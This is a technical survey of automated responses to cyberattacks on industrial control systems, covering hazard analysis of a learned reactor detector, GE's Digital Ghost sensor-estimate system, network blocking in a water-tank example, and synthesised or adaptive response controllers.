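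Clustering also weakens the common safeguard of acting only after two positives in a row. If errors were independent, two consecutive false positives would occur about once in 32,000 years. But if errors come in five-minute clusters, nearly every cluster passes this test and trips the reactor one second later than it would have on the first positive. An owner therefore needs to know the number of separate false alarms in each operating mode, as well as the error rate per decision.

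Cárdenas and colleagues saw no false alarms at the chosen thresholds in 1,000 simulated 40-hour runs of the reactor, or about 4.6 years of operation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if false alarms occur independently, the result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 0.66 a year. At that rate, and with one attack in ten years, only one trip in eight would be caused by a real attack.

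### Loss scenarios

The simplest scenario is an operating mode that the training data do not include. The owner may run the reactor at a lower production rate, change the composition of the feed or bypass a valve for maintenance. The readings are accurate and the reactor is working normally, but the network was not trained on similar examples, so it predicts poorly and the detector trips the reactor. A network trained on too wide a range of conditions may make the opposite error and label an attack normal.

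If engineers block trips whenever the plant reports that it is starting up, an attacker can disable the protection by forging the start-up signal. Khan and Madnick found a similar weakness in the voltage regulator, which relies on the status of a circuit breaker outside its control loop. If an attacker falsifies that status, the regulator may apply the wrong voltage even though its sensor and program work correctly.

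Stale data can cause both false and missed actions. In Diemert and Weber's water heater, a delayed reading of the incoming flow leads the managing program to choose control settings for conditions that no longer exist, and the water may overheat. In the reactor, the network may deliver a pressure reading ten minutes late during a rapid change. The detector then compares the old reading with a current prediction and wrongly labels the sensor false. An attacker can also record normal readings and replay them while the pressure rises, so the detector may fail to act.

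The detector's own actions can make its information out of date. Diemert and Weber advise analysts to consider cases where a program changes the system but fails to update its model of that system. After the detector isolates a controller, the reactor may behave in ways that did not appear in any training run. If the model still assumes normal control, its predictions get worse, more sensors look suspicious, and one false positive can lead to a replaced reading and then a trip.

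Several controllers may also send conflicting commands to one actuator. Suppose the detector trips the reactor and closes the first feed valve. The production rate falls, so the loop that controls it commands the valve to open again. The operator, who sees normal pressure, may do the same by hand. The safety system sends no command because its sensor also shows normal pressure. If the valve follows the latest command, it may open and close repeatedly. Even if the detector's command takes priority, the production loop's controller adds up past errors, so it may open the feed much too far when a long trip ends.

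Rules that prevent such conflicts can leave a program with no permitted action. Diemert and Weber describe this happening in their wireless network, which reports incidents to security staff. Interference cuts off some devices, and no new configuration meets all of the system's goals. The planning program therefore makes no change, and the staff never receive a report. The reactor's detector could fail in the same way if one rule blocks the trip and another blocks the use of estimates.

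An attacker may use the detector itself to cause harm. In the original experiments, forged readings of the production rate or of gas A could not make the reactor unsafe. If the detector can trip the reactor, a forged reading from any of the three sensors can stop production, so the production-rate and gas A sensors become worth attacking. Khan and Madnick describe a similar attack in which false feedback persuades a human operator that the voltage regulator has failed. The operator enables manual control, which the attacker then exploits.

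A passive monitor, too, can miss an attack, raise an alarm late, use stale data or misjudge an unfamiliar mode, and each error may lead an operator to do the wrong thing. A detector with authority to act can also compete for control of valves, take away the operator's view, substitute readings that drift and return to normal control too early. Its authority also lets an attacker stop the plant with a false reading, without deceiving a person.

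### Constraints that follow

Diemert and Weber distinguish changes that are safe in every condition from changes that are safe only in some. A trip seems to belong to the safe kind, but the start-up case puts it among the conditional ones. Replacing a reading and isolating a controller are conditional too. The design therefore has to check the relevant conditions before each action:

- The detector may act only in operating modes that its training and tests covered. The signal that identifies the mode must come over a path separate from the readings the detector checks.
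- Every reading must carry a reliable time stamp. If a reading is too old, the detector may raise an alarm but may not act on it.
- A trip must have support from a second measurement that an attacker cannot forge together with the first.
- Isolation must leave a working local controller, and the operator must keep an independent view of the pressure and a way to stop the reactor.
- Each valve must follow a fixed order of priority. The safety instrumented system comes first, and the detector may never delay or cancel its trip. The production loop must stop adding up errors while a trip lasts.
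- Estimates must expire. If the permitted error is 100 kPa and the estimate drifts by 10 kPa an hour, the limit is ten hours.
- Normal control may return only after staff have checked the sensor against an independent measurement and removed the attacker's access.
- The detector must complete an action within its time budget. If no permitted action remains, it must alert the operator at once and leave the safety system free to act.

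Some of these constraints conflict. Requiring a second measurement reduces false trips, but an attacker who blocks that measurement can prevent a necessary one. The requirement is tolerable only if the safety system can still trip the reactor without the detector. Waiting for staff to confirm that the attacker has gone prevents an early return to normal control, but it may keep the controller on estimates longer. If the ten hours run out before staff confirm this, the operator needs another safe option, such as manual control with an independent pressure gauge or a planned shutdown. Limiting logic could enforce several constraints, but it cannot provide an independent sensor or a second route to the controller.

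### Adaptations for learned controllers

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) builds tests into the analysis because analysts learn about a neural network mainly by testing it. The method is for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. Analysts divide the program's task into phases and test the program in each phase under increasing disturbances. They then trace the failures to unsafe control actions, change the training and repeat the tests.

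Senczyszyn and colleagues use a simulated delivery drone as their example and divide its flight into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing. In calm air, the drone avoided a single tree on all 20 flights, but it broke the rule to stay at least 25 centimetres away, which the success rate alone doesn't show. With three trees, it succeeded on 90% of flights. Wind reduced its success rate around a single tree to 95% at 4.5 metres a second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. The researchers concluded that the drone was safe to use in conditions close to those it was trained in, with winds of up to 4.5 metres a second. This is generous, since the drone still failed on 5% of flights at that limit. Even 20 successes in 20 flights are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14%.

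For the reactor, the phases could be start-up, steady production, changes of production rate and shutdown. Engineers would vary the sensor noise, message delays, valve speed and feed composition in each phase and record when the detector takes an unsafe action. These tests would show in which phases the detector might have authority. For a security analysis, engineers would also have to search for the smallest false signal that triggers or prevents a trip, because RL-STPA tests a grid of preset disturbances, while an attacker looks for the worst one.

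Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 studies and found that only two modelled how developers built the learned system, while the rest covered only its operation. Their method, DeepSTPA, adds data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment to the control structure, and also shows the layers inside the network. Applied to the reactor, it would treat the choice of training runs as a control action. Unsafe control actions would include leaving out start-ups and retraining the network on data that an undiscovered attacker had falsified. An analyst who studied only the running detector might see the false trip without finding its cause in the training.

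### What STPA-Sec cannot supply

STPA-Sec identifies how an action could cause harm but does not give the probability of that harm. The attack rate, false-positive rate and cluster lengths used above are assumptions from outside the method. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that their variant gives no quantitative results and is more complicated than other methods. A plant owner cannot decide from the table of unsafe control actions alone whether the detector prevents more harm than it causes.

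STPA-Sec does not rank its findings either, so someone still has to judge which ones deserve money and attention. The lack of ranking matters more as lists become cheaper to produce. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used a language model to help apply STPA to a program that recommends hiking trails. The model produced 1,159 hazards for less than two dollars, which they reduced to 50 under human supervision.

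The method also cannot prove that a list of hazards is complete, and different analysts may draw different diagrams. Diemert and Weber believe that their standard diagram and checklists make results more repeatable, but they did not test this by giving the same system to several teams. Testing the learned component does not ensure completeness either. Senczyszyn and colleagues warn that their tests may miss rare cases and that a simulation may differ from the real world.

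Nuclear engineers have tried to supply the missing numbers by combining methods. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2020) describes a procedure from the research institute EPRI and Sandia National Laboratory that combines STPA with fault trees. A fault tree shows which combinations of events are enough to cause an accident, and analysts can add probabilities where they have data. For the reactor, one combination would be a forged pressure reading, a missed detection and a failure of the safety system. Engineers can use maintenance records to estimate how often a valve or sensor fails. They have much less evidence for estimating the probability of the attack, because it depends on a person who may change plans after learning how the detector works.

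## A gas turbine that keeps running on estimated readings

The 2011 reactor replaced forged readings only in a simulation, but General Electric (GE) has since tried the same kind of response on a full-size gas turbine. Its system, Digital Ghost, looks for false signals and gives the turbine's controller estimates instead, so the turbine can keep producing power during an attack. The first project ran from October 2016 to September 2019 and cost about $4.1 million. The US government paid about $3.0 million of that, according to the US Department of Energy's *Cyber Attack Detection and Accommodation for Energy Delivery Systems*.

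The project was partly a response to Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme while sending false feedback that hid the damage. Government Technology's *GE Teaches Electric Power Plants to Self-React to Computer Hacks* reports that a modern power plant has as many as 1,000 sensors, none of which was used for cybersecurity at the time. GE's team decided to use these sensors to look for an attack's effects on the machine rather than for the malicious program itself.

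### Learning the boundary between normal and abnormal

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to turn a shaft. Its controller adjusts the fuel flow and other inputs in response to readings such as speed, pressure and exhaust temperature. Digital Ghost monitors these readings together with the controller's set points and commands.

GE's engineers simulate attacks on a digital twin, a detailed computer model of the machine, and combine the results with data from real plants to train the software. The software summarises the signals' recent behaviour as numbers called features, such as averages, rates of change and departures from physical relationships. Training fits a boundary between the features of normal runs and those of attacks. In operation, the software calculates the same features from live signals and raises an alarm when they cross the boundary.

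*Cyber-Physical Resilience for Wind Power Generation* (D'Amato, 2020) describes how GE prepared this training for wind turbines. Control engineers acted as attackers, ranked possible attacks by risk and broke the riskiest ones down into simple components. They then adjusted the size of each component until its effect on power, mechanical loads or fatigue life was just large enough to matter. This produced more than 170 types of attack and 7,500 simulated cases, alongside more than 500 normal scenarios.

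D'Amato also states in the slides that the method handles "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that defenders do not yet know about. This is plausible because a forged reading has the same effect on the turbine however the attacker got in. But the detector could still classify an attack as normal if nobody simulated its physical effects.

### Separating false signals from true reactions

Suppose an attacker forges a low exhaust temperature reading. The controller adds fuel to raise the temperature, so fuel flow and power output climb. All three signals now look abnormal, but only the temperature reading is false.

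The second stage, localisation, has to tell them apart. Digital Ghost has a separate boundary for each signal. If several signals cross their boundaries, the software checks whether each change is independent or an earlier one could have caused it through the control loop. If the software also rejects the fuel and power readings, it loses evidence it needs to estimate the temperature, but if it uses a forged reading, the estimate will be distorted.

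*Cyber-Physical Protection for Natural Gas Compression* (Nielsen, 2020) reports results for the version for gas compressors, which pump natural gas along pipelines. In simulation, localisation identified the attacked subsystem in at least 99.3% of cases, with a false-positive rate of 1%. However, each subsystem contained between four and 16 signals, and the next stage requires identifying the one false sensor among them, which is harder than identifying the subsystem.

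### Replacing the false signals

The third stage, neutralisation, estimates the true values of the attacked signals from the signals the software still treats as reliable, and sends the estimates to the controller. *Cyber-attack detection and accommodation algorithm for energy delivery systems* (2017) presents an early version that combines machine learning with knowledge of the turbine's physics and keeps the estimates within set bounds. The researchers tested it in a detailed simulation.

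Unlike the reactor's model, which predicted readings from valve commands alone, this method uses live measurements. Its estimates can therefore follow a real disturbance that also affects the trusted sensors, and their errors need not grow with time. But it also depends more on localisation, since the measurements help only if they are genuine.

*Cyber-Attack Detection and Accommodation for the Energy Delivery System* (Nielsen, 2018) describes a later, harder simulation in which a smaller gas turbine rose from 30 megawatts to its normal full output and back while six of its 15 monitored signals were under attack. Load changes are a good test because the estimates have to follow moving values.

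### The Greenville demonstration

GE then tried all three stages on a real 9HA.02, a gas turbine that can produce more than 500 megawatts. Its test stand in Greenville, South Carolina, can run such a machine at full speed and full load, with more than 4,000 instruments attached. GE Research's *Physical Domain Approaches to Reduce Cybersecurity Risks Associated with Control Systems* (2020) describes the set-up. Engineers added a bias to the signals from three critical sensors, so that the controller received false values. In December 2019, GE Research (2019) announced that Digital Ghost had detected, located and neutralised these "small, stealthy" attacks while the turbine was running.

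This is much stronger evidence than a simulation would be that the software can work with a real controller and real sensor noise. But the 2020 slides identify the sensors only as A, B and C, and neither the slides nor the announcement gives the size of the biases, the error of the estimates or how long the turbine ran on them. Neither reports a comparison run without neutralisation, like the one Cárdenas and colleagues made for their reactor, so the turbine might have kept running anyway if GE's biases were small enough.

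GE often describes Digital Ghost as 99% accurate. According to the 2019 announcement, this figure comes from simulations and laboratory tests before Greenville and covers detecting and locating threats, not neutralising them. *AI-driven digital twin speeds up cyber-defense for control systems*, in eeNews Europe, attributes the company's figure to simulations and field trials. Neither account states whether one decision covers a second of operation or a whole simulated run, so readers cannot use the figure to estimate how many false alarms to expect each day.

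The compressor project's detector found 98.05% of attacks in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. On a separate set of simulated runs it found 92.8%, so the share of attacks it missed rose from about 2% to 7%. The false-positive rate also fell, from 1% to 0.63%, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the detector performed less well on a new set of simulations, and a real compressor is likely to differ from the simulations more than they differ from each other.

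### The 40-millisecond argument

GE wanted the system to act without human approval because its newest gas turbines adjust themselves every 40 milliseconds. Government Technology reports that this is far faster than people can react.

The argument shows that software has to calculate the estimates, but not that it has to decide when to start using them. An operator could approve the switch to estimates once, and the software could then supply a new one in every cycle. The time budget, not the controller's cycle time, determines whether there is time to ask the operator.

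GE's figures suggest that the turbine can tolerate false readings for a while. eeNews Europe reports that Digital Ghost detects threats within seconds. If detection takes two seconds, the controller will have made 50 adjustments based on the false reading by then. A large bias might soon cause damage or a trip, before an operator could investigate. But GE's team also worried about attacks like Stuxnet, which wear out equipment over months or years and would leave an operator plenty of time.

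A better reason to replace readings automatically is that a trip, the usual quick response, would take hundreds of megawatts off the grid. In its project description, the Department of Energy asks for power generation that is uninterrupted and safe for the equipment. It also asks the team to predict how the grid's frequency and voltage might change while a plant runs on estimates.

### Unfamiliar conditions and missing evidence

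The GE Research slides from 2020 list three subjects for further work: conditions absent from the training data, signals that the other sensors reveal little about, and ways to measure whether operation stays stable.

Stability is a concern because the estimator becomes part of the control loop. When the controller changes the fuel flow, the trusted signals change, the estimator revises its output, and the controller responds again. If the estimates exaggerate each change, the controller may overcorrect repeatedly and make the turbine swing between too much fuel and too little. Engineers can check for this in the conditions they simulate, but GE's researchers concede that they may be unable to guarantee stability outside the training region, and that the turbine's permitted operation would have to be limited accordingly.

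The problem of uninformative sensors can arise even in familiar conditions. Suppose a trusted temperature rises by *c* degrees whenever the attacked temperature rises by one degree, and the trusted reading may be wrong by *e* degrees. An estimate that works backwards from the trusted reading may then be wrong by

*e* / *c*.

If *e* and *c* are both 0.5, the possible error is one degree. If *c* is only 0.02, the possible error rises to 25 degrees, even though the trusted sensor is just as accurate. GE's researchers accept that such errors may be too large for the turbine to keep operating. They suggest identifying the sensors affected before installation, warning operators that the software cannot replace those sensors, and protecting their signals with encryption and authentication.

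More training data can extend the range of conditions in which the software works, but if the data is collected during operation, an attacker could shift a signal so slowly that the software learns the false values as normal. Nielsen's 2020 slides propose using the physics of the machine to limit what the software can learn, which should at least prevent it from accepting physically impossible combinations of readings.

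### A model that falls back outside its competence

GE proposes "humble AI" as a remedy for unfamiliar conditions. Guterl (2019), in *Judgment Call*, explains the idea with the help of Colin Parris, then head of software at GE's research centre. Engineers define the region in which a learned model is competent, for example as a range of temperatures and pressures. If conditions leave that region, an older, more predictable algorithm takes over. TechTarget's *How GE uses a 'Humble AI' approach to manufacturing* adds that GE later gives the model new data to enlarge the region.

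GE tested this on two wind turbines and on the combustion controls of gas turbines, and energy output improved by 1 or 2 percent. The learned model in these pilots was used to improve efficiency, and falling back lost only some of that gain.

Falling back to the older algorithm is harder during an attack, because that algorithm also needs sensor readings and the attacker may have forged the one it relies on. Returning to normal control would then put the false reading back into the control loop. A safe fallback for Digital Ghost would need an independent sensor, a controller that works without the attacked signal, or an orderly shutdown. An attacker might also trigger the fallback by forging readings that make conditions look unfamiliar.

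Methods for recognising unfamiliar conditions have become more precise. Goldfarb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PMDT*, developed several for models that predict maintenance needs in nuclear plants. Some check whether the inputs resemble the training data. Others compare the model's internal representation of a new case with those of earlier cases. Still others calculate a range that should contain the true answer and treat a wide range as a warning. An automated process can handle the prediction if there is strong evidence that the model is competent on that case, and otherwise an expert reviews it.

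Goldfarb and colleagues found that their models easily reached the target for detecting faults, but that a low false-positive rate was harder to achieve in realistic situations. Referring doubtful cases to an expert works well for maintenance, which can usually wait, but a turbine that must have a replacement reading within seconds still needs a safe automatic fallback.

### Wind turbines and gas compressors

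In October 2018, GE Global Research (2018) announced $12.6 million in government funding for three further projects, including work on wind power and natural gas. The wind project's software has more possible responses than Digital Ghost used in Greenville. It can estimate the attacked readings, switch to a backup controller (with or without reducing the power output), or shut the turbine down. The first two are reconfigurations and the third is a trip, so the software also has to choose how drastically to respond.

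According to D'Amato, these responses could safely neutralise 171 types of attack in simulation. The US Department of Energy's *Cyber-Physical Resilience for Wind Power Generation* (2021) gives a more modest target for the planned product, which was to neutralise more than half of all attacks by itself and keep false positives and missed attacks below 1% each. An owner would still need another response for the attacks it could not neutralise.

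D'Amato also set out a cautious commercial plan. The first product would only detect and locate attacks and send its findings to the customer's existing monitoring systems. Later versions would add neutralisation, so customers could observe the detector's false alarms before letting it change any readings. The plan included a field test in Lubbock, Texas, an assessment by a red team (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and a product launch in December 2022.

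GE had earlier delivered a prototype from the compressor project to Idaho National Laboratory for a red-team test. Nielsen listed the test as complete in October 2020, but his slides don't include the results. Those results would be valuable because GE's own engineers designed the simulated attacks on which the detector had scored so well. According to the same slides, the software could keep the compressor running for more than 50% of the attacked signals.

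GE later demonstrated the system at a working compressor station in New York state. *Cyber Physical Protection for Natural Gas Compression*, the project's final report, calls the demonstration successful but says only that the algorithms could "potentially neutralize" an attack. The US Department of Energy's *CX-024070* (2021) had approved connecting the equipment to the station's network without any change to normal operation, which suggests that the demonstration tested monitoring rather than control by estimated readings.

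### Slow progress towards a product

In 2017, GE expected to release detection and localisation in 2018 and neutralisation in 2019. Nielsen's 2018 slides list validating the automatic response and getting people to accept it among the project's main challenges. His 2020 slides add that operators do not trust AI whose reasoning they cannot follow.

In 2023, GE received a patent, *Systems and methods for controlling an industrial asset* (D'Amato, Dokucu and colleagues, 2023), which concerns control during a cyberattack. But the US Department of Energy's *From Innovation to Practice* (2024) still classed Digital Ghost as "emerging", a category separate from technologies that were already on sale, available as open-source software or in use on the grid. GE Vernova, which took over GE's energy business, was turning detection and localisation into a product but still researching neutralisation.

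As of December 2026, seven years after the Greenville demonstration, GE Vernova does not appear to have announced a commercial version of neutralisation. The part of Digital Ghost closest to market leaves the response to people.

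## Blocking messages and commands on a plant network

Digital Ghost gives a controller substitute readings, whereas an industrial intrusion-prevention system drops messages that a detector flags before they reach a controller, sensor or valve. Dropping a single message is the mildest form of isolation, and shutting a device's network port is among the most drastic. Either can protect the process or disrupt it, depending on which messages are lost and what the plant is doing.

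### Inline and indirect blocking

An inline system sits in the path of the traffic and can drop a flagged message itself. It also delays every message a little, and if it crashes, it may cut the link. In *Transforming the Network into a Filter*, Bechtel, Müller and colleagues consider the delay from a central firewall unacceptable for real-time traffic. They propose spreading the firewall's rules across the industrial switches that already carry the messages. Two of the four authors are affiliated with Belden, which makes such equipment.

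In an indirect system, the detector reads a copy of the traffic and instructs a firewall or switch to block a sender, a receiver or a connection. Normal messages are not delayed, but the first malicious message arrives before the new rule takes effect. The new rule may also contradict an existing one, such as one that lets a PLC command its valve, so the software must be able to resolve such conflicts. *A Machine Learning-based Approach to Build Zero False-Positive IPSs for Industrial IoT* (2020) found little earlier work on connecting detectors to firewalls automatically.

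### A water tank, message by message

Lamberts and colleagues describe a minimal network in which a PLC requests a reading from a sensor and then commands an actuator. Suppose that such a network controls a 10,000-litre water tank. Customers draw 10 litres a second, and the inlet valve supplies 30 litres a second when open. The PLC opens the valve at 5,000 litres and closes it at 9,000. Every second, the devices exchange four messages:

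1. The PLC asks the sensor for the level.
2. The sensor replies.
3. The PLC sends the valve a write command, "open" or "close".
4. The valve confirms the command.

If an attacker sends "open" when the tank is nearly full, dropping that command prevents an overflow and does no harm. If the detector instead wrongly blocks the PLC's "close" command at 9,000 litres, the network protocol, TCP, resends it because it gets no acknowledgement. If the second copy gets through, the valve closes perhaps a second late and the tank takes in an extra 20 litres. But a detector that flagged the first copy will probably flag the second too, and because TCP delivers messages in order, later commands on the same connection have to wait. The valve then stays open, and the tank gains 20 litres a second and overflows after 50 seconds.

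A dropped reading affects the tank more indirectly, through how the PLC responds to the missing data. If the PLC keeps using a last received level of 8,900 litres, it never sends "close", and the tank overflows after 55 seconds. If engineers programmed the PLC to close the valve when readings stop, the tank instead takes almost 15 minutes to run dry. The 2011 reactor tolerated 20 hours of blocked sensor messages, but this tank can overflow in less than a minute unless its PLC has a suitable fallback.

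Shutting the PLC's network port stops both readings and commands. The valve stays in its current position unless it has its own fallback. An open valve then overfills the tank within about four minutes, and a closed one lets it run dry within 15. If the sensor and valve are instead wired directly to the PLC, the tank keeps working, but the operator can no longer monitor it.

Indirect blocking can prolong the effects of an attack. If an attacker's "open" command reaches a valve and the detector then blocks all write commands to it, the PLC cannot close the valve.

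### When blocking does more harm than the attack

This danger is why Lamberts and colleagues warn against simply blocking suspicious traffic. *Automatic Reaction Strategies and RTU smart Policies* (Panzieri, Corbò and colleagues, 2014), a report from the European research project CockpitCI, similarly warns that a badly chosen response of any kind can leave a system worse off than the attack would have. According to the report, administrators weigh a response's chance of success, the effort it takes, the risk of getting it wrong and how long its effect lasts.

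Doing nothing also has risks. *Awareness and Reaction Strategies for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Cazorla, Alcaraz and Lopez, 2015) argues that immediate automatic responses can stop a failure from spreading between connected infrastructures, but that a wrong one could be catastrophic. The paper requires a response to cost less than the attack it prevents.

With false alarms, that requirement is too weak. If *p* is the probability that an alarm is real, *H* the harm that blocking would prevent and *C* the cost of blocking, then blocking pays on average only if

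*pH* > *C*.

In the earlier calculation without clustering, about one alarm in 333 was real. If each block costs $1,000 in lost production, blocking on every alarm is worthwhile only if it prevents more than about $333,000 of harm per real alarm.

*C* also changes from minute to minute. Blocking the valve's commands does no harm while the valve is in the right position, but causes a flood if the tank is about to fill. Cazorla and colleagues found that most response systems calculate a cost for each response once and keep it fixed. Recalculating it from current conditions is more accurate but more complicated.

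An attacker can also exploit the blocking system. Modbus TCP, a common industrial protocol, does not authenticate messages by default, so an attacker may be able to send malformed messages that appear to come from the PLC. A system that blocks the apparent sender then cuts off the real PLC. Blocking an address is also a weak defence against an attacker who can change it, although Panzieri and colleagues think it at least gains time.

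*A Machine Learning-based Approach to Build Zero False-Positive IPSs for Industrial IoT* tries to eliminate wrongful blocks, as its title indicates. That is the right error to concentrate on, but a test without mistakes cannot show that the error rate is zero, and the same limit applies to the reactor's runs without false alarms. A detector that made no mistakes on a million normal messages could still block up to about 260 legitimate messages a day on a network that carries 1,000 a second (at 95% confidence, if errors are independent).

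NIST's guide treats security in a plant as subject to the plant's performance, reliability and safety requirements. Delaval, Mocanu and their co-authors draw on its 2015 edition to rank availability first, integrity second and confidentiality last. Office IT traditionally puts confidentiality first, so cutting off a suspicious computer is an easy decision there. In a plant, cutting one off gives up availability, the top priority, to protect integrity and confidentiality.

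### A response controller that keeps stated properties true

*Discrete Control of Response for Cybersecurity in Industrial Control* (Delaval, Hore and colleagues, 2020) describes a system whose response depends on the state of the process. The system receives alarms from a separate detector, which could be learned. When an alarm marks a PLC as compromised, a network switch shuts the PLC's port and another PLC takes over its programs. This is possible only if several PLCs can reach the same sensors and actuators over the network.

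Each control program has a nominal version with full functionality, a degraded version that needs less computing time, and a safe mode that puts the program's part of the plant into an emergency stop. Some programs have critical phases, such as a step timed by the PLC's internal clock, during which they cannot move to another PLC.

The designers state nine properties that the response has to respect:

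- Exactly one version of a control program runs each part of the plant.
- A PLC runs only programs that are compatible with it, fit in its memory and finish within its cycle time (three properties).
- More important programs get better versions, whether their importance is fixed or changes with the process (two properties).
- Any part of the plant can go into emergency stop at any time, and if stopping one part requires stopping another, both stop (two properties).
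- A PLC under attack runs no programs.

Engineers could write response rules by hand and then check them against this list. Delaval and colleagues instead use controller synthesis, in which software derives the rules from a model of the plant. The model separates events that the response system cannot influence, such as alarms, critical phases and the operator's emergency stops, from its own choices, which are the version of each program and the PLC that runs it. If *t*(*i*, *j*) is the time that program *i* takes on PLC *j* in its current version (zero if it does not run there), the timing property is

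*t*(1, *j*) + *t*(2, *j*) + … + *t*(*n*, *j*) ≤ the cycle limit of PLC *j*.

For a PLC under attack, the sum has to be zero.

The synthesis software explores the states that the model can reach and rules out every choice that could lead to a broken property. It rules out only these choices, so several may remain, and the response controller picks the one that keeps the most programs in their nominal versions. If the software cannot find a solution, the engineers learn this before installation rather than during an attack.

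Delaval and colleagues simulated three programs on two PLCs:

| Program | Nominal version | Degraded version |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 20 ms | 10 ms |
| P2 | 30 ms | 15 ms |
| P3 | 25 ms | 15 ms |

The first PLC runs P1 and P2, which together use its full cycle limit of 50 ms. The second runs P3 and has a limit of 40 ms. An alarm flags the first PLC while P1 is in a critical phase. P2 moves to the second PLC and runs there in its degraded version, which together with P3 takes exactly 40 ms. P1 cannot move, so its part of the plant goes into emergency stop.

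The response controller chooses the permitted response that keeps the most programs in their nominal versions, so it can stop a part of the plant that could have kept running. If the alarm came outside a critical phase, all three programs would fit on the second PLC in their degraded versions (10 + 15 + 15 = 40 ms). But keeping even one of them nominal leaves room for only one other, so the controller would stop the third. Engineers could correct this by adding a penalty for emergency stops.

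Delaval and colleagues connected real PLCs to a simulated two-tank process to check that the actions were technically feasible. They report how long synthesis takes, but not how much time passes between an alarm and the takeover. Synthesis happens before installation, so it does not slow the response. However, synthesis time grows exponentially, which limits the method to about seven programs on seven PLCs. Engineers would have to divide a larger plant into segments.

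The synthesised controller is an elaborate form of limiting logic, and it prevents several of the unsafe control actions that STPA-Sec finds. For example, it never puts two programs in charge of the same valve or moves a program during a critical phase. But it treats every alarm as true. In the simulated example, a false alarm would stop one healthy part of the plant and degrade the control of another, even though all nine properties would still hold.

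False alarms also use up the spare capacity. In the model, a PLC that has raised an alarm never becomes available again, and the guarantee assumes that at least one PLC remains unattacked. With two PLCs, one false alarm removes the only backup and a second invalidates the guarantee. Delaval and colleagues did not test false alarms. They also assumed that the response system can always reach the healthy PLCs, which may not be true when an attacker floods the network. They planned a larger experiment with about 10 PLCs to study such attacks.

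### Moving programs and rewriting firewall rules

The Grenoble group later applied the idea to larger systems. In *Self-reconfiguration of industrial control systems as a response to cyberattacks*, Vaudey, Delaval and colleagues (2024) describe the plant using the terms of IEC 62443, a series of security standards that divides a network into zones linked by controlled connections called conduits. When a detector reports a compromised device, the response controller searches for a new arrangement of programs that satisfies all the constraints. The group tested it on computer-generated models and on real PLCs that run a small training factory.

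A preprint also called *Self-reconfiguration of industrial control systems as a response to cyberattacks* adds responses such as switching on countermeasures or opening conduits. It measures resilience as the number of devices an attacker has to compromise before a critical program must stop. This measure is more useful to a plant owner than detection accuracy because it describes what happens to the process.

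When a program moves to another PLC, the firewall rules must change too. Suppose the firewall lets only PLC 1 send commands to a tank's valve. If PLC 2 takes over, the firewall drops its legitimate commands and the takeover fails. A doctoral thesis from the group, summarised in LIG's *Reconfiguration des systèmes de contrôle industriels en réaction aux cyberattaques* (2025), describes a system that automatically isolates the compromised device, chooses another device to run its programs, transfers their current state through backup managers and rewrites the firewall rules to permit the new connections.

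Each new permission also gives an attacker another route. If PLC 2 is also compromised and the detector has missed it, the rewritten rule lets the attacker command a valve that was previously out of reach. A false alarm about PLC 1 can therefore weaken the plant's defences even if production continues.

According to LIG, the response was fast enough to keep the training factory under control, but on large synthetic models, the search for a new arrangement took too long to react in real time. The thesis proposes that engineers calculate the arrangements in advance or that the software use a simpler method that finishes in a fixed time but may not find the best arrangement. For a process like the tank, getting a mediocre arrangement in five seconds is far better than waiting two minutes for the best one.

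### Software-defined networks

In a software-defined network, a central program sets the forwarding rules for all the switches, whereas in an ordinary network each switch largely determines its own. The program can change these rules while the plant is running. A detector connected to the program can use it to drop a flow of messages, send the flow through an inspection device or route the flow around a compromised part of the network.

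A network can block a single connection without shutting down a whole switch port. If a PLC exchanges messages with a valve, an operator's screen and an unknown computer, the network can block the unknown computer and leave the other two connections in place. However, standard rules match only addresses and port numbers, so they cannot distinguish a request to read the valve's position from a command to change it. Telling these apart requires equipment that inspects the contents of each message, which adds delay.

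*Software defined response and network reconfiguration for industrial control systems* proposes a three-tier architecture for software-defined responses, and Etxezarreta's doctoral thesis, *Software-Defined Networking Approaches for Intrusion Response in Industrial Control Systems* (2024), covers the same subject. Central control makes these responses flexible, but it also gives one program authority over every connection in the plant. One wrong rule can therefore cut many controllers off from their sensors at once, and an attacker who takes over the program can do this deliberately.

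### Responses that escalate

Panzieri and colleagues distinguish static response systems, which choose responses in the same way throughout an attack, from adaptive ones, which adjust when a response fails. They point out that a response can fail because it is the wrong remedy or because there was no attack, so an adaptive system should either try another response or run the detection again. Besides blocking, CockpitCI's list of responses includes steps that interfere less with the process while the system gathers evidence, such as recording more data, switching on additional detectors or demanding further proof of identity.

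Elicha and Lopez, researchers in Málaga, published an adaptive system called EAIRS in *Dispatching advanced and adaptive intrusion responses for IIoT-based systems* (2026). The system has five possible actions: do nothing, restrict a device's outgoing traffic, restrict traffic in both directions, disable password logins and freeze current sessions, or kill every process that is not on an approved list. It uses fixed rules for familiar anomalies and a learned agent for the rest.

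Each action starts with a reputation score of 100, which drops if a device raises another alert soon after the action. Once the score falls below a threshold, the fixed rules may no longer use that action and the learned agent takes over. The rules also choose harsher measures when an anomaly persists.

Elicha and Lopez tested EAIRS on a test bed that imitates an energy generation site, with real PLCs, field devices and industrial protocols. They attacked it from a computer on the same network:

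| Attack | Time to first response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Network scans | None | The detector missed them |
| Guessing passwords | About 4 minutes on average | EAIRS restricted traffic in both directions and the device recovered |
| Exploring a device after logging in | None | The detector missed it |
| Downloading malicious software | About 0.8 minutes on average | EAIRS restricted traffic in both directions and the device recovered |
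| Sending data to an outside server | About 0.5 minutes | The attacker undid the firewall changes, EAIRS escalated to the two harshest actions, and recovery took about 7 minutes |

The last attack is a good argument for escalation, because the first response alone would have failed. But the delays would be long for some processes. The 0.8-minute average is 48 seconds, and the tank overflows 50 seconds after a missed "close" command, so the four-minute average would be far too slow.

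EAIRS chooses its actions based on processor use, memory use and network traffic. Unlike the Grenoble controller, it has no information about whether the process is in a critical phase. Each action has a fixed penalty for its effect on the device's normal work, and the learned agent also takes into account how critical the device is, but neither the penalty nor the device's criticality changes with the level in a tank or the pressure in a reactor.

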